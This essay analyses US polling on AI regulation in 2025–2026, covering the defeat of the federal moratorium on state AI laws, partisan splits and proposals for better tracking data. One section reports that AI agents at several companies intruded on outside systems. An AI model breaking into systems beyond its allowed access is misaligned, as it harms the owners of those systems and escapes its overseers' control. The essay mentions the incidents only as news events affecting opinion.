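Most of the public wanted strict rules for AI before the moratorium was proposed, so coverage of the moratorium can't have caused that opinion. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe a national survey from April, the month before House Republicans put the moratorium in the bill. Fifty-eight percent of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

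General concern about AI didn't rise during the fight either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, on a question repeated from year to year, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025. But neither poll asked about state laws. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about the moratorium both before the coverage began and after the vote, so opinion on the moratorium itself may have changed without being recorded.

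It is harder to tell whether public opinion caused the vote. Senators may have acted on latent opinion, guessing that voters would punish them if a chatbot harmed a child and no state could respond. They were also under pressure from state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors, who publicly opposed the moratorium and had their own laws and powers to protect. Eichen and colleagues don't claim to know the senators' motives. The margin also overstates how much senators agreed, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to strike it once it was sure to lose.

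Experience with AI could help explain why people wanted regulation in April, but not why the moratorium collapsed in the last hours before the bill passed. Disputes over data centers are an even weaker explanation, because the moratorium mainly covered laws on AI systems, not where companies could build. The timing fits bargaining among officials best. The Trump administration later returned to preemption although the public still wanted more regulation, which is hard to explain if policy simply follows opinion.

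### July to November 2026

The next case has many more polls, but its events came too close together to separate easily. Starting in July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had intruded on outside systems. On July 28, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, and Trump rejected the idea the next day. Pollsters conducted at least five national surveys between September 16 and October 5, four weeks before the midterms.

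Much of the public's unease about AI dates from 2023 or earlier. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The increase followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with the tenfold growth in coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues measured, so the timing doesn't show whether people were reacting to the product or to the coverage. The share was again 52 percent in June 2026, after three more years of heavy coverage.

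Other repeated questions did show opinion worsening in 2026, but mostly before news of the break-ins could have had much effect. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, published on July 29, reported on a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. Gallup (2026) reported that, in the same survey, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent, and young adults' views worsened the most.

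Experience explains this earlier change at least as well as Washington coverage does. Few young adults are likely to read Punchbowl News, but many are looking for their first jobs. Local disputes over data centers are another plausible cause, since people see their electricity bills whether or not they read about AI policy. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job losses. Opposition to nearby data centers also grew among voters in both parties between January and July.

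Growing use of AI does not seem to explain the change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults now use chatbots, up substantially since 2024. Heavy users are still the most hopeful group in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), but if using AI made people like it, opinion should have improved as use spread. Perhaps most heavy users liked AI before they started using it, or worries about jobs and bills outweighed what people enjoyed about chatbots.

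Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* offers a different explanation, in a chart whose title says opinion changed as people learned more. The share of Americans who chose a statement about AI's risks over one about its potential rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026. But the chart tracks only opinion, so it can't show what people learned or whether that affected their views.

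The evidence on whether public opinion changed after the break-ins is mixed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a result it described as "little changed" since March. But the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that a poll taken a week earlier found a clear change. Both may be right, because a break-in at a distant company may well change how dangerous people think AI is, even if it doesn't change what they expect from AI in their daily lives.

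The best before-and-after comparison comes from YouGov's polls for The Economist. YouGov asked adults in late spring whether AI was advancing too quickly, and registered voters answered a similar question in the October poll that Hendrix compared with others.

| AI is advancing too quickly | May 29–June 1, adults | October 2–5, registered voters | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 82% | +11 |
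| Independents | 59% | 74% | +15 |
| Republicans | 66% | 59% | -7 |
| Everyone | 65% | 71% | +6 |

The overall rise is not much larger than sampling error could produce, and registered voters probably follow politics more closely than other adults. Even so, if people had reacted only to the break-ins, all three party groups should have become more worried. If they had only followed party leaders, independents should have changed least, but they changed most. The simplest explanation is that the news worried people in general while Trump reassured some Republicans, although the change in who answered could account for part of the pattern.

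The choice of baseline greatly affects whether opinion appears to have changed. In a poll taken on May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, the same figure as in October. Anyone who used the May poll as the baseline would conclude that opinion hadn't changed over the summer. But the answers to the May question add up to 100 percent, so people apparently couldn't say that they didn't know.

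The split between liberals and conservatives over whether AI could end humanity has developed over a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that it could, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same events, so events alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. They may have read different coverage, followed different leaders, or trusted AI companies and the government to different degrees.

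Amodei's call and Trump's reply came a day apart, so no poll can separate their effects. Trump's main argument for speed, that China might overtake America, hadn't persuaded most people two weeks later. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

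Some politicians were following opinion. The Washington Post, which Hendrix cites, reported on September 13 that Democrats had "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack. By then, Fox News and Pew had published polls in which around six in ten Americans said AI was moving too quickly. Democratic candidates were drawing on unease that already existed, though their attacks may have widened the gap between the parties.

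Coverage of the break-ins may also have reached fewer people than Washington assumed. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident. More people had probably heard of it by October, but none of the repeated survey questions described here has results from after the midterms. The election results don't show whether opinion changed either, because few voters ranked AI among their main concerns.

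### What data would separate the explanations?

Most pollsters ask about AI too rarely to show whether coverage or public opinion changed first. Our World in Data (2026) described two YouGov surveys as among the few sources that track opinion on AI over time, and YouGov updates them twice a year. The summer's disclosures, Amodei's call and Trump's reply all fit between two updates. A short weekly poll with the same wording and kind of sample would be much more useful, especially alongside a daily count of articles and newsletters.

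The Annenberg Public Policy Center could do something similar with individuals, because it has already interviewed many of the same people twice, finishing around the time of the first disclosures. In a third interview, it could repeat the same questions and also ask whether people had heard of the break-ins, which outlets they used, and whether a company planned a data center nearby. If only people who had heard of the break-ins became more worried, the news would be the likely cause. If the change depended on which outlet people used, framing might be responsible, though researchers would have to allow for the opinions that led people to choose that outlet. If worry rose mainly near planned data centers, local experience would be a better explanation.

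Researchers could also use the delay between an incident and its disclosure. Companies know when their models broke into other systems, and the public usually finds out later. If opinion changes only after the disclosure, as searches did after the Setzer and Raine lawsuits, then the report affects opinion, not just the incident. Researchers could test framing as well if a group of news outlets agreed to publish articles on one AI bill in randomly chosen weeks, with a randomly chosen emphasis, while a pollster tracked their readers' opinions.

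Even this wouldn't explain policy, since a poll can't show why a senator voted as she did. Researchers would need dated records from congressional offices, such as logs of constituents' calls and meetings with lobbyists, and successive drafts of a bill. For the moratorium, these could show whether senators turned against it after hearing from voters, reading the coverage, or getting a call from their governor.
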